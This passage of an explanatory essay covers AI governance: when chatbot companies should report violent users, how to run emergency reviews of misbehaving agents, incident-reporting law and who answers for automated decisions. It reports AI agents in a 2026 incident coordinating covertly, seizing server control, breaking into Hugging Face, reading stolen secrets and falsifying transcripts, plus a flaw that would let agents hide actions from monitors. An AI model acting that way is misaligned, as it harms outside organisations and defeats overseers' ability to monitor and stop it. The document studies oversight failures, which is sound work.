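Users who plan violence may never write down the target, the weapon and the date in one place, so a company that waits for all three before reporting a user will miss many of them. Banning a user does little to reduce the danger, and the company may no longer be able to monitor the user, who can return under another name or carry on without the chatbot. A mistaken police visit, even a frightening one, is rarely as bad as a shooting.

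An early report can also help someone before an attack. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) relays a USA Today report about a 25-year-old man in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police went to check that the woman was safe. She had saved many of his messages, some of them threatening. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but he pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

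The police could warn the possible victim named in that report, and that person could confirm the threat. A lower threshold for reporting is easiest to defend in such cases. It is harder to defend when a user describes violence against no particular person, because officers may have nothing to check except the user.

The Florida officers also received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. His messages were clear enough on their own, but in a doubtful case the replies might show that the user and the chatbot were writing a story. A company that reports early should send both sides of the conversation.

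### The case for reporting rarely

To find the few dangerous users, a company has to analyse what everyone writes. Geist (2026) argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that a conversation with a chatbot resembles a private message more than a public post. An earlier Canadian bill, which lapsed in 2025, exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for most harmful content. The government added these safeguards after critics objected that a previous plan would encourage platforms to monitor users and report them quickly. Geist warns that extending the lapsed bill to chatbots would bring back the same surveillance.

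There is also a safety argument for a high threshold. People troubled by violent thoughts may stop mentioning them if they expect a visit from the police, or switch to a model that runs on their own computers, where no company can see what they write. Either reaction would lower the detection rate. No one knows how many people would react this way, so the argument cannot be used to determine where the threshold should be.

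The harm to people who are wrongly reported is easier to document. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child abuse. As Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in August 2022, Google closed his account and reported him. The police then got a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and photographs.

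The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not reach the father, whose phone number and email address had stopped working when Google closed his account. The father learned of the investigation from a letter ten months after he took the pictures. Google still refused to restore his account. A company can avoid part of this harm by keeping a way to contact users after a ban and by reversing the ban if the police clear them.

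### A legal duty like a therapist's

The model for such a duty comes from California. In 1969 a student killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university therapist that he intended to. The therapist had alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff. In 1976 the state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously endangers, if they recognise the danger or should have recognised it by professional standards. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

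A duty like the one that binds licensed psychotherapists would stop AI companies from choosing their own threshold. It would also give their investigators a legal reason to insist on a report when managers worry about publicity. The plaintiffs who sued in September want mandatory reporting of foreseeable violence, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI replies that the existing duty does not apply to it, because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The court has not yet ruled on this.

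An AI company's reviewer has only a transcript from a stranger, whereas a therapist knows the patient, sees perhaps a few dozen people a week and can ask questions. If the law punished companies only for failing to report, they would protect themselves by reporting almost everyone, and the police would get something like the 120,000 wrong reports in the example. A duty that applied only once a company knew of a threat could instead lead companies to monitor less so that they could avoid it. A workable law would need a minimum standard of monitoring, protection for careful decisions not to report, and some penalty for careless reports.

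Duties to warn may also have side effects. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients increased homicides by 5%, possibly because therapists avoided treating them or patients became less open. This is one study of a different profession, but it is a good reason to measure the effects of any new duty to report users.

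A duty copied from California's, which depends on there being identifiable victims, might not have required a report about the Tumbler Ridge account. According to Infobae, OpenAI's lawyers say that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If Mother Jones is right about the mall, the user had named a place, but visitors to a famous mall may not count as identifiable victims.

### An independent body to receive reports

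US companies already report child abuse through an intermediary, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI explains in its child-safety report for early 2025 that the centre reviews each report and sends it to the police. OpenAI sent the centre 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

A similar body for threats of violence could compare reports from several companies. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026), Van Rootselaar had apparently made a Roblox game that simulated a mall shooting, and had posted about guns on Reddit. Local police had been to her family's home after she started a fire. Each company had only part of this information, and a body with access to all of it would have had stronger grounds to act than OpenAI's reviewers did.

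Its staff would also have no product to protect. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that at present "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them.

The Google case is a warning, because that report went through the national centre and still led to a police search. An independent body also adds delay and could build up files on thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. To limit what these files reveal, companies could send the conversation without the user's name, and the body could ask for the name only if it found the threat credible. It would have to delete dismissed cases after a fixed period. For an immediate threat against a particular person, the company should still call the police directly.

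Given these limits, an independent body would probably improve reports more than a new threshold would. Moving the threshold reduces either missed cases or false alarms but increases the other, while evidence from other sources can reduce both.

### Why one case cannot set the threshold

The reviewers had to judge the June 2025 account before the shooting made it look like an obvious danger, and among all the other accounts that looked similar, most of which presumably led to nothing. If they saw 1,000 equally alarming accounts that year and one user went on to attack, the chance of an attack, judged from the messages alone, was 0.1%. If they saw only ten, the chance was 10%, and the case for a report was far stronger. The shooting is equally terrible in both cases, so it is not evidence of which figure is right.

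It is also unclear what a report would have achieved. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, and officers who visited in June might have found no plan and no grounds to act. Or they might have connected the messages with the earlier fire and kept watch. In the Tarasoff case, the police received a warning, but the killing still happened.

Organisations cannot set the threshold from the Google case either. It shows how much harm a wrong report can cause, but not how many children other reports protected.

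A company can test new criteria on a few thousand old accounts, including an attacker's, with names and outcomes hidden from the reviewers. The criteria look reasonable if reviewers would refer the attacker's account and 20 others, but if they would refer half the sample, the police would receive too many reports to use. OpenAI has said that it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account, but it has not said how many others it would refer by the same standard. It could publish that number in the Community Safety Report it plans for 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

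## Running an emergency review and reporting its result

In most emergency reviews, an organisation has to judge its own work, and some of the reviewers may have built the agent or promised its results to someone else. They have to decide within minutes or hours whether to stop the agent and later explain the decision to people who were not there, and a written procedure makes both tasks easier.

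### The steps of a review

| Step | Choice to make | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the emergency | Which flags are serious enough, and who may declare | Waiting until someone is sure |
| Name one person in charge | A senior manager, or whoever is on duty and may pause the activity | Several managers each assume that another is leading |
| Preserve the records | Copy the evidence first, or stop the harm first | Repairing the system and erasing the evidence |
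| Take a provisional decision | Continue, restrict or pause, and until when | Setting no time at which someone must decide again |
| List what would justify resuming | Which facts and tests to require | Restarting once the visible fault is gone |
| Record dissent | How to collect it, and who receives it | Writing down only what the group agreed |
| Notify | Whom to tell first, and how much | Waiting for the full investigation |
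| Close the review | Which tasks must be complete | Closing it as soon as the service is running again |

Suppose the benefits agency's monitor raises a flag at 7 p.m. because an agent seems to be sending the tenant database to an outside address. The duty reviewer should be able to declare an emergency herself. If a call with five colleagues costs £500 and an hour's delay in a real leak does £100,000 of harm, under the cost rule she should declare one once the chance of a leak exceeds about 0.5%. Staff will hesitate to declare emergencies if managers hold mistaken declarations against them. A written trigger helps, such as any level 4 flag that the reviewer cannot dismiss within ten minutes.

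The person in charge makes the decisions while others look for the facts. She needs the authority to pause the agent, and she should not be the manager whose project will be late if it stops. If she goes off shift, she logs her successor's name and the time.

If the leak is still going on, staff should stop it before copying the records. Pausing the agent is better than shutting it down completely, which may erase whatever it held in memory. Staff should then copy the logs to a place where the agent cannot write before restoring anything.

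The provisional decision might be to keep the agent paused until 9 p.m. The person in charge must then decide again, and the agent does not restart by itself. The decision should expire early enough to leave other options open. If staff need two hours to prepare the midnight payments by hand, they must know by 10 p.m. whether the agent will be back, so an expiry at 9 p.m. leaves time for one short renewal.

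Soon after the pause, the group should write its conditions for resuming, before pressure to restart builds. The conditions should be specific, for example that staff know what the agent sent and why, that they have checked every other agent with the same access, and that someone outside the project has tried and failed to reproduce the leak. "The problem is fixed" is too vague. If a condition turns out to be impossible to meet, for example because nobody kept the log, the agency can still restart the agent, but a named person should accept that risk in writing.

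The person in charge can collect honest disagreement by asking for everyone's view before she gives her own. Anyone who disagrees with the decision adds to the log their reason and the evidence that would change their mind. Accounts of the Tumbler Ridge decision still differ on how many OpenAI employees wanted to contact the police, and such a log could have settled the question. The dissent should also go to someone senior to the person in charge while there is still time to act on it.

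Notification should begin during the review, starting with whoever can still prevent harm. The city council might be able to block the outside address that evening, so it should get a provisional notice at once. The review can close when the harm has stopped, the people affected know about it, and every remaining repair has an owner and a date.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's handling of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented case for assessing these steps. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several signals that staff saw before anyone stopped the tests that caused the attack.

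| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses an unauthorised message board, and some agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board's existence or importance |
| 27 June | A security tool detects a scan of the research network | On-call responders | They trace it to a test of hacking ability and advise that the test need not stop |
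| 5 July | After a server fails, an alert leads staff to signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders | They take the server offline and rebuild it, and tests resume on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI staff | They contact Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool detects unusual use of internal accounts | Incident responders | They begin to stop the tests at 17:37 |

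The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so three of the five signals came early enough for OpenAI to prevent the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely agrees, conceding in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

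#### Why the early signals did not stop the tests

On 27 June the responders found out where the scan came from. This may have reassured them, because scanning a network is normal in a test of hacking ability. But knowing the cause of an activity does not establish whether anyone permitted it, and the responders had also found agents exchanging messages through a shared server. A triage form should have separate questions about cause and permission.

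It is harder to say whether they should have stopped the test on that evidence alone. To judge that fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts led to nothing, just as we could not set the threshold for calling the police from one shooting.

The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. By then responders had found an unauthorised administrator account, so they knew that agents had taken control of a server. They closed the known weaknesses, removed the exposed credentials and reported a flaw to the software's developer. These steps dealt with the server, but a fuller list of conditions for resuming would also have required an explanation of what the agents had been trying to do and whether they had worked together.

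The team that had seen the message board in May could have helped with that explanation. Its observation and the June scan should have been in the same case file as the July outage, and anyone who read all three together would have had good reason to keep the tests on hold. Grouping alerts by cause, which keeps cascades small, would also have helped here.

OpenAI did better at preserving records. Responders had preserved the old server's storage before the server was rebuilt, which cleared the message board. Other records from the incident were less trustworthy. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. A review therefore needs at least one record that the agent cannot alter, such as a log kept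 by separate network equipment.

#### From the alert to the last shutdown

On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. During that gap, at 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud services, according to the technical report's timeline.

Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI blocked new runs of the test on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of research models was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It then found one more version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. An organisation can't confirm that it has stopped a model without a complete list of the places where the model runs, and it is better to compile that list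 before an emergency.

OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating the same attack separately. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them in its own response. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its records. If the two companies had compared such details when they spoke on 17 July, they might have realised three days earlier that they were investigating the same attack, although OpenAI's staff had no reason then to suspect their own agents.

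OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement on 20 July and the public on 21 July. It later added dated updates at the top of its public notice so that returning readers would see the changes first. It was much slower to tell some of the other organisations its agents had affected, including the Australian agencies.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing plan for safety incidents. Severity-based triggers will define what staff must escalate, including attempts to cross a security boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get past another organisation's security. The procedure will specify which teams must take part and who has the authority to pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify the people affected and approve a restart. In August most of this was still in progress, and the technical report does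 not list the triggers or name the roles.

The most concrete change is the rule to pause when responders cannot clear a highest-priority flag within 30 minutes. OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, so if the flag isn't cleared, a pause should follow within about an hour of detection. The rule makes pausing the default, whereas in June the test continued unless responders had a reason to stop it.

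If the rule had applied on 19 July, a pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and unusual account activity might not have counted as one. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that a letter to US lawmakers describes an automatic kill switch in development. A false stop would waste some of OpenAI's computing time and delay a result, so stopping a test automatically is easier to justify than stopping a rent payment.

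#### How much outsiders could check

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, and wrote a joint report. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they examined dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the narrower period, 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs or the events of 19 July.

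The joint report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did during the attack but weak evidence of how OpenAI responded. The account of who saw the signals in May and June, and what they did about them, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing. An organisation that commissions such a review should let the investigators extend the period under review, because the earliest signals are the best evidence of whether it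 could have acted sooner.

### The training pauses of August and September 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its research because of the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models for research in which they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused *reinforcement learning* (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, when the company published its account of the incident.

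Research had to meet new standards for isolation and monitoring before it could resume. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, which is sensible because that research may produce the evidence needed to restart other work. For the largest run, the company also wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. The announcement doesn't set how much "more evidence of alignment" would be enough, and until someone decides, engineers can't test for it the way they can test whether a network connection is closed.

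It also doesn't name who ordered the pause or who could approve a restart. OpenAI announced the two-week pause afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether it set an expiry time in advance or waited until its conditions were met.

In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start of the pause at about 20 September. NDTV's date may be mistaken, but if it is right, OpenAI paused about 18 days after the incident, which would be a serious delay.

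Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. It also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems and barred internet access for this training. Requiring such a test before resuming is much better than requiring only a fix for one known weakness, because the test can reveal weaknesses that nobody has reported. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more difficult route may still exist.

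The public learned only on 23 October that the September pause had ended, three weeks after training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had published findings the day before from a pilot review earlier in the year. They had discovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. For a pause of this importance, a retest by outsiders would be a reasonable condition for resuming, even if it adds a few days.

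As in August, none of these accounts names the person who decided.

### Who may halt, and who may overrule

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly describes how the company meets Californian and European rules for advanced models. Section 2.6 lists the ways OpenAI may learn of an incident, from automated monitoring to a call from a journalist, and leaves the details of severity and escalation to an internal plan. Response teams investigate the incident and, "if necessary", contain it. Section 6 makes OpenAI Ireland responsible for complying with the EU's code and another OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law. Neither section specifies which roles may halt a model or overrule a halt.

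The two sections also set no deadline for informing the board of an incident. The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sees important changes to the framework. According to the technical report, this committee also oversees safety and security practices generally, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, makes recommendations to management.

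Other OpenAI documents fill some of the gaps. Staff paged by the monitoring system are allowed to end the experiment in question. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, management makes the final decisions on safeguards, and the board can reverse them. An earlier beta version gave the Safety Advisory Group a fast-track process for emergencies and called for safety drills. A responder on duty at night would have to read all these documents together to find out whether she could stop a training run and who could restart it.

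Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these roles may have changed. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left the approval of response plans to internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council. These arrangements were designed mainly for planned decisions about whole models, which can take weeks, so they offer limited guidance for an emergency at night.

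A deployer can write clearer rules on a single page. At the benefits agency, they might look like this:

| Decision | Who may take it | Who must know, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an agent | Any duty reviewer | The service manager, at once |
| Extend the pause | The person in charge of the review | Everyone who relies on the agent, before the expiry time |
| Restart the agent | The service manager and the head of security together | The duty reviewers, before the restart |
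| Overrule a pause against the reviewer's advice | The chief executive, with written reasons | The board, within 24 hours |

These rules make it easier to stop an agent than to restart it, which suits most agents because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than an unsafe restart. The agency also needs a manual substitute for work that people depend on every day, or the rules will delay rent whenever two managers are hard to reach. Under the rule in the last row, the chief executive can correct an overcautious reviewer, but only in a way that the board will see.

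### Legal duties to report

Organisations must report some incidents to a public authority. The table summarises four sets of rules. Article 73 is part of the EU's AI Act, and the code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are US state laws on developers of the most advanced models.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In effect from |
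|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious cyber-security breach | 5 days after becoming aware | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware | As above | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days after becoming aware at the latest; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | See below |
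| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for an imminent risk, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident with an advanced model | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

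The entries for the EU code follow The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. All the entries are simplified, and a company should check them against the current official texts before relying on them. The last column for Article 73 needs particular care because in 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The company's lawyers need to establish whether its duty to report has also been postponed. New York also amended the RAISE Act in 2026, so older summaries may give a different recipient or start for the 72 hours.

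Most of these duties fall on the system's supplier. A deployer such as the benefits agency should find out in advance how to reach its supplier in an emergency, because the supplier may have only days to report something that the agency noticed first.

Many worrying incidents fit none of the triggers. In one case, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web points out that this caused no clear security breach or measurable harm, so the EU code's categories do not cover it well. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks without disclosing them. The company said it had treated the episode as *misalignment* (a model acting against the goals or limits its developers intended) rather than as a security incident.

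### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited to combine several cases into one report. One of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about eleven months earlier.

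Any OpenAI employee can now flag an incident. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). They then put the case on one of three tracks (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*).

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
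| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, or may involve notifying outsiders or a wider safety review | None |

The two fast tracks improve on waiting for months, and they cover cases the law largely ignores, such as the wiki. The slow track is the weak point. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone there, so the cases that matter most to outsiders would have no deadline. Complex cases do need more time, and a hasty account may be wrong or help an attacker, but OpenAI could still promise a short first notice within 12 business days that gives the date of the next update.

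The framework also leaves the choice of track to the company. A manager who wants to avoid publicity has a reason to call a case complex and put it on the slow track. An outside body could check for this by reading a random sample of slow-track cases each year, along with some cases that OpenAI decided not to publish. The published reports can't be used to estimate how often misalignment occurs, as OpenAI itself warns.

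### How "becoming aware" can reward slow triage

The EU deadlines in the table run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident. The reason is sound, because nobody can report what they don't know. But a company's own procedures affect when it becomes aware. The time from the event to the report has three parts:

time to report = time to detect + time to become aware + legal deadline

Suppose a monitor flags a break-in on day 0, a reviewer opens the flag on day 2, the security team confirms the break-in on day 9, and lawyers classify it as a serious breach on day 16. Only the last step, reporting the breach, has a legal deadline, which is five days.

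| The company becomes aware when | Report due |
|---|---|
| The monitor raises the flag | Day 5 |
| A reviewer opens it | Day 7 |
| The security team confirms the break-in | Day 14 |
| Lawyers classify the breach | Day 21 |

A company that counts from the last step can take three weeks to report and still claim to have met a five-day deadline. If it hired more reviewers and finished triage a week earlier, its report would also be due a week earlier. If nobody ever opened the flag, the company could argue that the five days had never started. These delays can happen without managers planning them, because a backlog of unread flags has no legal consequences, while a confirmed incident brings in lawyers and a regulator.

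Starting the count at the first flag would remove this advantage but create other problems. In the invented example, 181 flags a day remain after the second check, and about 100 of them are false. A regulator who received a notice about each one would soon stop reading them. Companies might also run fewer monitors to raise fewer flags.

A better starting point for the reporting deadline is when a reviewer opens a serious flag and cannot dismiss it within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. New York's legislature used a similar idea in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also allowed the 72 hours to start once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The law could also treat a company as aware of any flag at the highest severity level after, say, three days, even if nobody has opened it. The first notice could be a few lines marked as provisional,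 which the company can withdraw if the flag proves false.

Whichever rule applies, the company should record when the monitor raised the flag, when someone opened it, when someone confirmed it and when the company reported it. A regulator who sees those four times can tell a difficult investigation from a flag that waited two weeks in a queue. For OpenAI's alert on 27 June, such a record would include when staff decided that the test could continue and who made that decision.

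## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the benefits agency also runs a monitor that looks for fraud. A tenant declares a rent of £650 a month. Her landlord's letter gives the same rent as £150 a week, so the monitor compares 650 with 150 and flags her for claiming more than four times what she pays. A reviewer approves the flag after two minutes, the agency suspends the payment, and the tenant misses a month's rent.

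Someone who asks who is responsible for this may have any of four questions in mind.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Answer in the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the outcome? | Whose actions made a difference | The vendor whose monitor ignored the rent period, and the reviewer who approved the flag |
| Who could have prevented it? | Who had the power, the information and the time | The manager who set the reviewer's workload, and the reviewer if she had time to read the letter |
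| Who must explain it? | Who owes the tenant reasons and holds the records | The agency, through a named official |
| Who pays? | Who should bear the loss under the law or a contract | The agency, which may recover some of the money from the vendor |

The landlord also helped cause the error by quoting a weekly rent, but did nothing wrong. The agency may owe the tenant money even if all its staff behaved well. Disputes drag on when each party answers only the question that suits it, as the vendor, the school district and the police did after the Kenwood false alarm.

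### The reviewer who approved the flag

The reviewer was the last person who could have stopped the suspension, and the words "per week" were in the file. Her approval was meant to be a check, but reviewers have little reason to open the letter if they never answer for what they approve.

Holding a reviewer responsible for a decision is fair only if she could have done the job properly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes what happens otherwise in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which many accounts blamed the operators although their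 instruments had misled them.

An investigator has to establish a reviewer's working conditions before deciding how much blame she deserves. A reviewer with two minutes for each flag has a stronger excuse for a wrong decision than one who had ten minutes, the flagged letter on her screen and the power to dismiss the flag. It would be wrong to excuse the second reviewer just because a computer made the first mistake.

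### The manager who set the threshold and the staffing

Suppose the fraud monitor raises 120 flags a day, of which 20 are correct. Reviewers wrongly approve 1% of the 100 false flags when they have ten minutes for each flag, and 10% when they have five. A manager who allows only five minutes therefore raises the number of wrongful suspensions from one a day to ten. Nobody can tell whether a particular tenant would have lost her money anyway, but the five-minute limit caused nine of the ten suspensions, and disciplining individual reviewers would not address that cause.

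*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison that supports holding the manager responsible. If an investor sets her buying and selling prices in advance, it is fair to treat any trade within those limits as hers. Similarly, a manager who sets a threshold has taken part in every decision that follows from it, including those he never sees.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven reach a similar result in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which proposes two conditions for such control. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The fraud monitor fails this condition because it responds to the digits in the letter instead of the rent. *Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand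 what it does and its effects, and can see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A manager who understands the monitor's error rates and sets its limits may satisfy the tracing condition without opening a file, and even a reviewer who approves hundreds of flags may not know how the monitor works. The conditions do not determine how to divide blame between several people, or who should compensate the tenant.

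The manager may also have a good defence. He may have asked for two more reviewers and been refused, or relied on the vendor's error rates, which turned out to be false. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a survey in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, whose holder often could not halt a deployment. If the manager could not halt this one, whoever refused him the reviewers should answer for the workload. He can show that he asked for them only if he did so in writing and the agency kept the request.

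### The deployer and the vendor

From the tenant's point of view, the agency as a whole should obviously answer for the decision. It chose the monitor, benefits from using it, and is the only party she deals with. She has no way to find out whether the vendor, the reviewer or the manager made the decisive mistake.

The agency cannot shift the blame to the software either. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that deployers cannot excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have predicted exactly what an agent would do. The court decisions they rely on require the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the precise way it happens. Published reports of agents exceeding their instructions have made that kind of harm foreseeable.

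If only "the agency" is blamed, nobody inside it has much reason to change the threshold. A large penalty on a public body may also come out of money meant for tenants. It therefore makes sense for the agency to pay while named people explain and correct the decisions they controlled.

Whether a deployer should have to pay without proof of fault is a harder question, and Blycha and colleagues regard it as unsettled. They warn that such a rule would discourage organisations from using agents if those organisations had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. This concern is serious for an agent that could do unlimited damage, but weaker for wrongly suspended benefits, because the agency can estimate the number and size of claims from its own error rates.

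The case for holding the vendor responsible is that it designed the comparison between 650 and 150, and only the vendor can correct it for every customer. Customers may also assume the vendor has dealt with the legal risks. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe this problem in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over software that screens job applicants. Workday argued it was only a software provider, while employers assumed it was handling compliance. In July 2024 the court allowed a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed, but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

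The vendor can reply that it did not choose what a flag would trigger. The same flag might lead one agency to telephone a tenant and another to stop paying her rent. A fair division of responsibility would make the vendor answer for hidden defects and false claims about accuracy, and the deployer for the threshold, the staffing and the response. Their contract can settle who bears the cost, but the tenant should not have to wait for them to agree.

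Developers may also have to answer for how they develop and test their systems. According to Blycha and colleagues, the State of California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The courts have not yet ruled on that claim, or on whether OpenAI owed a duty to the victims in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

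### A name beside every approval

Blycha and colleagues propose a system that would make these questions easier to answer. It registers each agent to an identified person or company and checks each action against written legal terms before the agent takes it. If the terms do not settle a case, the system sends it to the responsible person. It then carries out exactly the action that person approves and records the approval under their name. If too many cases arrive, the system narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver.

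Recording who approved an action makes careless approval visible and lets an appeal panel know whom to question. Blycha and colleagues point out that an approval sent through an ordinary messaging service is weaker evidence, because people can edit or delete messages, and a message may not show whether the sender had the authority to approve the action.

But a reviewer's name on a decision is poor evidence that the reviewer had real control over it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term *fictional human oversight* for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in charge but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. They want organisations to test whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from pressure. If any of these is missing, recording every approval could build the moral crumple zone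 into the software, because the log would show the reviewer's name on every approval and never the manager's.

Blycha and colleagues concede that their design does not cover the quality of a person's evaluation. Limits on the number of cases would give a reviewer more time, but not the landlord's letter or protection from a manager who resents dismissed flags. Blycha and colleagues have not measured the effect of their proposal but plan to estimate it with simulations. Kasneci and Kasneci's paper is a perspective with no new experiment, so it does not establish how common fictional oversight is.

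An organisation can meet much of the objection by recording the conditions of each review as well as the name. The tenant's file would then contain these entries:

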